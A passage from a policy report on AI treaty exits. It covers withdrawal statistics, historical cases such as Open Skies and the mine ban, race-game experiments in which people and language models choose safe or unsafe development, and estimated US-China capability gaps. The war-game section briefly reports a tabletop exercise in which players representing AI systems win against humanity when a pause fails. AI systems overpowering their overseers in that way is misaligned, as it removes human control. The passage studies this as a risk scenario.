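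A second dataset, from Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, covers 2,579 multilateral treaties of every kind that states registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and made 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while others remained bound. More than nine in ten of the treaties had no such exit. Of the 572 exits, 222 were the first from their treaty and 350 came after another state had left. Schmidt described exits as contagious and studied the first ones separately for that reason. The count alone cannot prove contagion, because states would leave an outdated treaty one after another even if they did not influence each other.

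### Whether the treaty survives

An AI treaty might outlive its first exit even if a few others followed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied how often organisations survive withdrawals. They used a survival model, which estimates how much an event such as a withdrawal changes an organisation's risk of ending in the next year, after allowing for its size, region and purpose. They counted an organisation as ended when it had fewer than three members, closed its secretariat or went ten years without a general meeting. Of 532 organisations, 136 ended between 1909 and 2014. About 13% of withdrawals were from organisations that later ended, and only 7% of the organisations that ended had previously had a withdrawal.

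Neither a single exit nor several in one year raised an organisation's risk of death by a statistically significant amount. But very few organisations both lost a member and died, so the estimate is imprecise. The best estimate is that a withdrawal multiplies the risk by about 1.6, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from 0.4 to 6.4, so a large effect can't be ruled out.

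An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas), was gloomier. It found that one in six withdrawals was followed by the organisation's death, and that the risk roughly tripled when a third of the members left. For the published version, the researchers removed two organisations in which the exits and the death were practically the same event. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that lost three-quarters of its members in 1979 and ended that year. The published version no longer finds that several exits are deadly, so that finding may have depended on a few such cases.

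The published study did find that the effect depends on which member leaves. When a founding member left, the organisation's risk of death rose about fivefold, perhaps because founders give an organisation much of its legitimacy. When an economically powerful member left, the estimated risk fell almost to zero, a result such a model gives when none of the affected organisations died in the following year. The researchers explain the lower risk by saying that the remaining members may unite or agree on reforms, and that the powerful state often comes back.

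The capable parties to an AI treaty would probably be both founders and economic powers, so these two results point in opposite directions for them. Survival in this sense would also be a poor measure of success. If both capable parties left, the treaty could keep its secretariat and annual conference, but its compute cap would restrain nobody able to exceed it.

Many states that leave later return. The share was 40% in the 2024 study and about half in the 2026 brief. The United States left the UN's educational and cultural organisation, UNESCO, in the 1980s and rejoined almost two decades later, in 2003. It left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. A state that left an AI treaty could also come back under a new government, but it would still have any models it had trained in the meantime.

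Most organisations require six months to a year's notice of exit, and some governments change their minds before it ends. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, then negotiated lower costs for itself and stayed. In 2016 Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia all announced within a few weeks that they would leave the International Criminal Court, and commentators asked whether the court was finished. Only Burundi left. The Gambia reversed course after its president lost an election, and South Africa did so after a domestic court ruled against the government. A notice period can therefore keep a series of announcements from becoming a series of exits. This is most likely when the departing state wants better terms, and less likely when it wants to be free of the treaty's limits.

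### What it costs to leave

States considering an exit of their own can look at what happened to the first leaver. Schmidt measured one of the harmful consequences. For each of the 222 first exits, he compared the treaty's remaining members with similar states that had never joined it. He counted how many treaties that the leaver already belonged to were ratified by each state before and after the exit. If the exit had only damaged the leaver's general reputation, both groups should have ratified fewer of these treaties afterward.

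Only the treaty's members ratified fewer such treaties after an exit. Over the following seven years, they ratified 7.9% fewer than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that meant a combined total of about 339 ratifications instead of about 368. The drop did not begin before the exit, so relations were probably not already failing for some other reason. The drop was larger when a major power left, and it spread more to agreements on other subjects after exits from security and economic treaties.

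Schmidt attributed this partly to anger at a broken commitment. When Charles de Gaulle told the United States in 1966 to take its troops out of France, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. President Lyndon Johnson ordered officials not to retaliate, but some still pressed for harsher terms in the negotiations that followed. The French case is useful because it concerns an alliance, and only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties. With so few, the 7.9% average is weak evidence about arms limits in particular.

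States that leave are also harmed in other ways. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) links withdrawal to worse political risk ratings from analysts and a lower chance of election to the UN Security Council, though the material losses were small on average. Harm of this size might keep a government in a body it only mildly dislikes, but losing about one treaty ratification in thirteen would hardly deter a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power.

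Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, found that after a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members reform it sooner in order to keep cooperating. But there are then fewer reforms to similar treaties with similar members, and this second effect is larger. The remaining parties to an AI treaty might quickly agree on new limits, as Britain, the United States and France did for warships in 1936, and then find it harder to settle related matters such as the trade in chips.

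### When an exit encourages imitators

The best evidence on whether people learn from another country's exit comes from Brexit. *Brexit domino?* (Walter 2020) used six surveys of about 59,000 people in the other 27 EU countries, taken every six months while Britain negotiated its departure. The surveys asked whether Brexit would leave Britain better or worse off in five years, and how people would vote in a referendum on their own country leaving the EU. About a quarter said they would vote to leave.

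Brexit did more to discourage voters elsewhere from following Britain than to encourage them. On a four-point scale of support for their own country leaving the EU, people who expected Britain to be much better off scored about 0.8 points higher than those who expected it to be much worse off, even after Walter allowed for their general opinion of the EU. Support for leaving fell after March 2019, when Britain missed its planned exit date, and recovered somewhat once Boris Johnson had secured a deal. Walter also surveyed 2,241 voters in Switzerland, which is outside the EU but has close ties to it, shortly before and after the missed date, and found that they became more willing to cooperate with the EU.

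These surveys measured opinion, and no government was deciding whether to leave. People who already favoured leaving may have persuaded themselves that Brexit would go well, and the statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Still, the surveys point to Brexit's unattractive example as a reason why the domino effect that politicians feared in 2016 did not happen.

How attractive leaving is depends partly on how the remaining members respond. Walter argued that offering the leaver generous terms saves some of the benefits of cooperation but tempts others to try the same thing, while refusing discourages imitators but loses those benefits. For example, the remaining parties to an AI treaty might offer the leaver a higher compute cap to come back. Any other party could then give notice in the hope of a similar offer.

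The rest of the Brexit pattern probably would not carry over to an AI sprint. The British negotiations lasted years, and voters elsewhere could watch without much risk. A sprinting state might gain a large lead before others could judge how it was doing. Its success would also threaten them, which British prosperity would not have done. A capable party might therefore follow because the leaver was succeeding or because it feared the leaver soon would. The clearest equivalent of a failed Brexit would be a serious AI accident in the leaver's country, which could make its rivals more cautious if they learned of it.

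### Five treaties that lost a member

A state that leaves an organisation gives up its own share of the services, votes and influence that members get. But when a state leaves an arms limitation treaty, its rivals lose the restraint they had accepted limits to get. The statistics on organisations therefore probably understate the chance that a rival would follow another state out of an AI treaty. They may be a fair guide to how members that could not build frontier AI anyway would respond.

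Four security treaties and one on climate show the range of outcomes:

| Treaty | First exit | What other members did | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement (about 190 members) | United States, November 2020 | All stayed | Neither |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (about 190) | North Korea, January 2003 | All stayed | Neither |
| Mine ban (about 165) | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, December 2025 | Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February | Common-cause exits |
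| Conventional Forces in Europe (30) | Russia, November 2023 | 22 NATO members suspended it | A cascade, but of suspensions |
| Open Skies (34) | United States, November 2020 | Russia left in December 2021 and 32 stayed | Exit cascade of one step |

**The Paris Agreement.** The United States was the world's second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases when it first left the agreement, so its restraint mattered a good deal to the other members. Walter noted that its exit did not create strong popular pressure to leave in other countries, and several governments publicly recommitted to the agreement. The United States rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

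The agreement makes it easy to stay because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. A government that wants to do less can do so as a member, and a count of exits would miss governments that followed a departing state in this way. An AI treaty with a fixed compute cap and inspections would give members less room to cut their efforts quietly, so a party that no longer wanted to accept the limits would have to leave, suspend its duties or cheat.

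North Korea is the only state to have announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. It gave notice in March 1993 but suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, claiming that only one day of the old notice remained. Other members still disagree about whether this withdrawal was lawful. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

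South Korea and Japan had the most to fear from North Korea, and both had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons, but neither left the treaty. For their security, they relied on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary, rather than on North Korea's restraint. Leaving would have put that promise at risk, along with their trade and their supplies of nuclear fuel. Even with this promise, about 70% of South Koreans in recent polls have favoured having their own nuclear weapons.

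North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging case for an AI treaty, since it led to nuclear weapons but set off no other exits in more than twenty years. But North Korea was poor and isolated, and its neighbours had a far stronger ally. If the United States or China left an AI treaty, the other would have no stronger state to turn to. A middle power might be in a position more like South Korea's. It could stay in the treaty if a friendly AI power offered it protection or access to advanced systems, although an ally that was itself racing would be poorly placed to uphold a treaty against racing.

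No state left the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines until 2025. On 18 March that year the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. Their situation had changed with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which Russia has used mines heavily. They were not following a Russian exit, because Russia had never joined the convention.

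These were mainly common-cause exits, though the five governments did influence each other. Acting together let them share the criticism, and a state that might have hesitated to be the first ever to leave did not have to do so alone. The shared threat made leaving attractive but not inevitable. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the convention and criticised the exits. Nearly all the members that did not border Russia also stayed. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension.

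Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since announced plans to produce mines, so these exits did lead to building. The case shows how an AI treaty could lose several members without any capable party leaving first. If a state outside the treaty made rapid progress in AI, the members that felt most exposed to it might leave within months of one another. Persuading one of them to stay would then do little to keep the others in, because their reason for leaving would remain.

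The 1990 **Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe** (CFE) limited the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep in Europe. Russia suspended its participation in 2007. Its complaints included NATO members' refusal to ratify an updated version until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015, and its formal exit took effect on 7 November 2023, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023).

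NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty. Keeping to it while Russia did not would be "unsustainable", the alliance said in a statement quoted in European Pravda's *NATO Countries Suspend Participation in Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* (2023). The American suspension took effect a month later and covered obligations to every other party, including allies. Some parties outside NATO also supported the move, according to Sullivan's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (2023).

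The allies' reason would have applied just as well in 2007, when Russia stopped complying. But they kept sending Russia data on their forces for four more years, and they kept to the treaty among themselves for another twelve after that, through Russia's seizure of Crimea and the first twenty months of its full-scale war in Ukraine. Russia's formal exit therefore probably did cause the suspensions, since nothing it had done before had led the allies to suspend the treaty. But the 22 allied members acted on one joint decision, so their suspensions count as a single response. They also suspended the treaty rather than leaving it, which makes it easier to resume.

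The suspensions led to little new weapons production. Most allies had far fewer tanks and guns than the treaty allowed, and those that were rearming had begun because of the war. The allies could be patient for sixteen years because they were stronger than Russia in most of the weapons the treaty covered. A capable party to an AI treaty would have less reason to be patient if a rival that had suspended its duties could overtake it within months.

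Of the five cases, the Open Skies Treaty had the clearest exit cascade. The treaty required members to share the pictures from their observation flights with any other member that asked. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, gave notice in May 2020 and left six months later. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but it expected America's allies to keep flying over Russia and pass their pictures to Washington. It asked the remaining members to promise in writing not to share them. When it did not get assurances that satisfied it, Russia began preparing its own exit in January 2021. It gave notice in June, shortly after the new American administration decided not to rejoin, and left in December.

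Russia had its own quarrels with the treaty and may have been glad of an excuse to leave. But it spent months seeking terms on which it could stay, and the American exit had plainly made membership less worthwhile for it. The other 32 members lost much less, because they could still fly over one another, and over Russia until December 2021. In the threshold model, Russia's threshold was one exit, and the other members' thresholds were higher than two.

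Open Skies kept 32 of its 34 members, but the two that left, the United States and Russia, had been the main reason for having the treaty. The flights that mattered most to European security ended with Russia's exit. The CFE treaty likewise broke down between Russia and NATO. In both treaties, the members that responded to an exit were those that had offered restraint or openness in exchange for the leaver's. In an AI treaty, those members would be the other capable parties.

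## Experiments and war games on racing decisions

No government has had to decide whether to follow another out of an AI treaty, so researchers have studied how people and language models make simplified versions of the choice. Most of the experiments use the same game, in which players race to develop a technology and can go faster by skipping safety work.

### The safe/unsafe race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race that takes W rounds of safe work to finish. In each round, a player can work safely, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is more than 1. A player that is always unsafe therefore finishes in W/s rounds. The players share a benefit b each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize B. An unsafe player may suffer a setback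 that wipes out its earnings. The chance of a setback grows with the share of rounds it has played unsafely, up to a maximum of p.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever is earning more and occasionally try something at random. Some players are always safe and some always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

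When the race is short and the prize outweighs everything else, two formulas describe the results. Earnings count per round, so finishing s times faster makes the prize worth s times as much. Two safe players get B/2 each and two unsafe players get (1 − p)sB/2 each, so the group does better by being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But a lone unsafe player takes the whole prize and leaves its safe rival nothing. A player that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe should therefore be safe only if

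1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 50% faster, everyone gains from racing when the risk of a setback is below 33%, and safe behaviour spreads by itself when the risk is above 78%. Between these limits, unsafe behaviour takes over even though all players would be better off safe. Han and colleagues found that adding racers mainly moves the upper limit. If a player thinks every possible number of unsafe rivals is equally likely, the same calculation puts that limit at 88% for three players and 94% for five.

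Conditionally safe players barely change these results, because they always respond one round late. If a rival is unsafe from the start and never stops, the conditionally safe player matches its speed from the second round but finishes half a step behind and loses the whole prize. A state that starts sprinting late and goes no faster than the first mover is in the same position. The prospect of being copied therefore does little to deter the first unsafe move in a short race. In a long race, where income from each round matters more than the prize, copying reduces the unsafe player's payoff much more, and safe and conditionally safe players do better.

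Most versions of the game assume that all players are alike. In 2022 Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues gave some players many more connections than others, and so more influence over whom the rest imitated. With this inequality, unsafe behaviour spread against the common interest under a narrower range of conditions, and persuading a few well-connected players could move the others towards safety. However, the players differed in influence rather than in capability, which is the gap that matters after an exit.

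Also in 2022, Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira let players sign binding agreements to act safely, with penalties for those who broke them. The agreements led to the best outcome for the group in every kind of short race the study covered. An AI treaty could penalize cheating in the same way. But a state that gives notice and leaves lawfully has not broken its promise, so to deter exits, the treaty would have to penalize leaving itself.

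These predictions describe habits that spread through a large population over many races. But two or three governments would probably run the AI race only once, so they could not imitate whoever did well in an earlier one.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the game on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other person. A safe move advanced the company one step and an unsafe move one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned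 in the race.

The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The rules give these average earnings, in points, to players who never change course, shown beside what people did from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
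| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

At the two higher risks, a player who expects a safe rival should stay safe, and one who expects an unsafe rival should be unsafe too, as in a stag hunt. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which makes a safe player who never retaliates easy to exploit. In a nine-round race at the highest risk, a single unsafe move against such a player would win the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an average of about 99 points.

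People hardly responded to the level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference. The 10% group was more reckless, but the researchers added it later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once regressions controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The researchers' evolutionary model normally predicts a much sharper change, from always unsafe play at 10% risk to conditionally safe play at 90%. It came close to the data only when they made imitation weak and random changes common.

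The rival's previous move mattered more. Among players who had made a safe move in the previous round, those whose rival had made an unsafe one had about 1.9 times the odds of making an unsafe move next. That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe move to about 65%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how one side responds when the other defects. It suggests that defection spreads, but that many people do not follow at once.

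Even that may overstate the effect, because some of what looks like copying may be two reckless players who happened to be paired. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis accounts for this by allowing some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. It finds that the same player's chance rises only to about 57%, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The researchers also warned that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so these associations don't prove that one unsafe move caused the next.

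The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. After rounds in which both players had been safe, each further step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe move. This result was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). After a rival's unsafe move, the gap between the players made almost no difference to those odds.

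The rules also rewarded players for following an unsafe opponent. If one player is unsafe in all nine rounds and the other copies from the second round on, the copier loses but earns about 17 points, instead of the 5 it would get by staying safe. It also runs no risk, because losers cannot suffer a setback. A state losing a real AI race could still cause a disaster with its own experiments, so in this respect the game probably makes people readier to follow than a well-informed government would be.

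In the experiment, a careful loser also keeps its few points whatever happens to the winner, whereas a state that stayed in an AI treaty could be ruined by an accident in the state that left. Han and colleagues found that their evolutionary results held when a setback hurt all the racers, but the experiment with people did not include shared setbacks. Participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2, and each had two minutes to make a decision alone. A head of government would have advisers, intelligence reports and voters, and much more to lose.

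### What language models did

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models, with each model playing against a copy of itself. They compared 60 records of play per model with those of the 340 people. The right-hand column shows what best predicted whether a player's next move would be unsafe:

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor |
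|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on what its rival did. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its behavior varied more with risk than people's did. Its games provide no evidence about retaliation because both copies were following the same rule.

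The models' play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Every game by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two patterns, both of which began with a safe move from each side.

When a line in the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the language models tested by Pham and colleagues made more unsafe moves. The share of such moves rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, attitude to risk, as measured in a separate gambling task, made almost no difference. A simulation that uses language models in place of governments could therefore reflect how the researcher described those governments more than what they would do.

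It is also uncertain how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, though five are small, cheap versions of their makers' systems.

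Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose or fell steadily. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players, so the figures do not isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

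GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 33% of the time when it was last, compared with 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. But the pattern reversed when the prompt described a bolder executive. Pham and colleagues suspected this was because unsafe moves had put the boldest players in front. Position had little effect on GPT-5.4-nano.

These larger races could have shown whether one player's defection spreads through a group, but the published results include only overall rates and the effect of position, not how the others reacted to the first unsafe move. The threshold model of exit cascades therefore remains untested in this game. A direct test would have one player start playing unsafe at a chosen moment and record who followed, in what order and for how long.

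### War games

War games include much of what the race game leaves out, such as alliances, threats, negotiation and disagreements inside a government. No published account of an AI war game describes a state formally leaving an AI treaty, but several cover a government's response to a rival's AI programme or attempts to slow a race.

Intelligence Rising began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and became a structured tabletop game a year later. Participants play the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. Its facilitators drew lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play over nearly four years. International agreements and the difficulty of making them robust were recurring themes. But the lessons are the facilitators' reflections and do not include a count of how many agreements held, so they do not show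 how often restraint survived.

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise connected with its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, Semafor reported, the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. People play governments, AI companies and AI systems. One participant described two games. In the first, an American government that took the danger seriously led an international pause, the pause held, and the human side won easily. In the second, China wanted to stop but the United States did not, and the AI systems won easily.

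China had little to offer in the second game because the United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. It could not even win over Brazil, an economic partner that was afraid to oppose Washington. At one point the players went beyond matching one another and used force, in missile strikes that destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively, but the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

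Two games are too few to show how often restraint holds, and the way the organisers set up the roles determined much of the outcome. In the first game, they made the American government more worried and more competent than they expect the real one to be. The contrast between the games is still useful for considering why it might matter which state leaves. If the stronger state left a treaty, the weaker one might be unable to stop the race by holding back, whereas a stronger state that stayed would have more to bargain with.

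The RAND Corporation has run the largest series, called Day After AGI. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine crisis scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players each. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total number of sessions in the hundreds.

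The scenario whose name most suggests a sprint and counter-sprint is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. A simulated national security adviser guides the players through a crisis that threatens American security or the economy and also marks a step towards transformative AI. In a companion report, also in *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the president's senior security officials, and their recommendations depended on whom they blamed for the crisis. If a state announced its exit from a treaty, other governments would know who had acted but would still be unsure what that state was building.

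This format can show how Americans in those roles might argue about a Chinese exit. Because every player is on the American side, it cannot show how Beijing would respond to their choices, and a cascade of exits depends on such exchanges. RAND's players have more relevant experience than people recruited online for a few pounds, but they also know that their mistakes will have no real consequences.

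An article in War on the Rocks defended war games as a way to study nuclear conflict, where there are no real wars to observe, and argued that much of their value lies in how players reach decisions. A game about a state leaving an AI treaty could record what each team believed about that state's lead in AI and what evidence would have persuaded the team to wait. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, has recommended an exercise on the related question of when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's AI development.

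## Measured gaps between AI programmes: could the others catch up?

Suppose a second state does answer an exit with a sprint of its own. Let it start d months after the first mover, from the same level, and advance at k times the first mover's speed. After t months the first mover has made t months of progress and the follower k(t − d). They draw level when

t = kd/(k − 1).

With a delay of six months, catching up takes 36 months if the follower is 20% faster and 18 months if it is 50% faster. A follower that is no faster than the leader never catches up. If both states start from the same level on the same day, neither has a head start, which is one reason notice periods matter.

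The two states may not be level on the day of the exit. If the first mover is already g months ahead, measured at its own speed, the formula becomes

t = (g + kd)/(k − 1).

The table gives the months from the exit until the follower draws level:

| Follower's speed (k) | Level, starts 3 months late | Level, starts 6 months late | 7 months behind, starts 6 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Never | Never |
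| 1.2 | 18 | 36 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 18 | 32 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 19 |

If the first mover was behind, g is negative. If a state leaves the treaty when it is seven months behind and its rival starts six months later, the state is still a month behind when the rival starts. It takes the lead only if the rival waits more than seven months.

A follower that eventually catches up may still be too late. If whoever is ahead T months after the exit gains a lasting advantage, the follower must move at least (g + T)/(T − d) times as fast as the leader, where g is its starting gap and d is its delay, both in months. With a two-year deadline and a six-month delay, that is 1.33 times as fast from a level start and 1.72 times from seven months behind. With a one-year deadline and the same delay, it must go twice as fast from a level start and more than three times as fast from seven months behind.

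### Why a steady lead can still grow

The formula measures progress in months, but AI may come to advance more in a month than it used to. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-month lead at that pace equals about 7 points.

Now suppose that AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, and that the leader gains 14 points in the first year of its sprint, 28 in the second and 56 in the third. A follower that repeats the same path six months later is 7 points behind after one year, 14 after two and 28 after three. The lead is still six months, but the capability gap has quadrupled. For the first half of the third year, the follower improves at half the leader's speed because it is still repeating the leader's second year.

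With this kind of acceleration, a follower shortens the lead in months if it progresses faster than the leader did at the same stage. To narrow the gap in capability, it has to progress faster than the leader does now, which is much harder. If progress gets harder over time instead, a lead of the same number of months becomes a smaller gap in capability.

### How far behind China is

By Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 seven months later.

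Estimates made in 2026 of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from a couple of weeks to nine months. In April CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that it had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag by six to eight months. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, the gap had shrunk to a couple of weeks. Dan Wang gave the newest overall estimate on 12 November, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs lead by six to nine months.

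Part of this spread comes from timing, because the gap between released models narrows when the follower publishes one and widens when the leader does. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By early December, Moonshot's model trailed the top closed models on the same index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

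The measured gap also depends on the test. *On Kimi K3*, an online review, judged that the model did better on benchmarks than in practical use and that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Britain's AI Security Institute tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. In July it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, though the newsletter Import AI (2026) noted that the gap was somewhat longer on tasks with many steps. The institute has since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performs about as well on three such tasks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

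A gap between models can look small as a percentage and still represent months of progress. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December 2025 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6. That difference is only 5% of the score, but at 14 points a year it amounts to more than six months.

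About seven months remains a reasonable central estimate of the gap between released models, and most careful estimates fall between four and nine months. Fedasiuk's estimate is the outlier, and it came just after a strong Chinese release.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public tests compare release dates, but a state deciding whether it can catch up needs to know how capable its rival's unreleased models are. The true gap is the public gap plus the number of months the leader holds back its models, minus the number of months the follower holds back its own. For example, if the public gap is seven months, and the leader holds back a model for four months and the follower for one, the true gap is ten months.

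*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment from the spring of 2026, shows how unreleased models can change estimates of the gap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implied a gap of less than two months. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Allowing for both raised the commenter's estimate to about six months, though the commenter was guessing at Moonshot's schedule.

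After an exit, both governments would have strong reasons to keep their best models secret, so the gap between their public models could stop reflecting the real one. Each would then have to rely on intelligence about the other's programme. A follower that underestimated the gap might start a sprint of its own that it had no chance of winning.

On today's figures, which state leaves first matters a great deal. If China left first while seven months behind, the United States could take up to seven months to respond without losing the lead, and would still be four months ahead if it responded after three. If the United States left first and China responded after three months, China would start its own sprint ten months behind.

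### How soon a follower could start

A party that had kept its chips running in its own data centres could begin within days, so its delay would be mostly political. A party without a suitable data centre would have to build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures that the fastest frontier facility so far was completed in around four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a site drawing a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 12 months. If the party built from scratch, d would therefore be at least four months, and a year is more realistic for the largest sites.

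Both figures assume that the builder can get chips, which is difficult for China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two bottlenecks: American controls on chipmaking equipment make it costlier for China to produce chips on the scale that frontier training needs, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* estimated that matching 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The larger cluster would use more energy and be harder to engineer.

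Electricity is less of a problem for China. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and an expert quoted by TIME called energy the key input on which America is least competitive. If China's supply of chips grew, it might build data centres quickly. If the United States sped up in response, it would have the chips but might have to wait for power.

These constraints also affect how fast a programme can move once it has started. Wang put American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. The gap between companies can be larger. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

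### Catching up by copying

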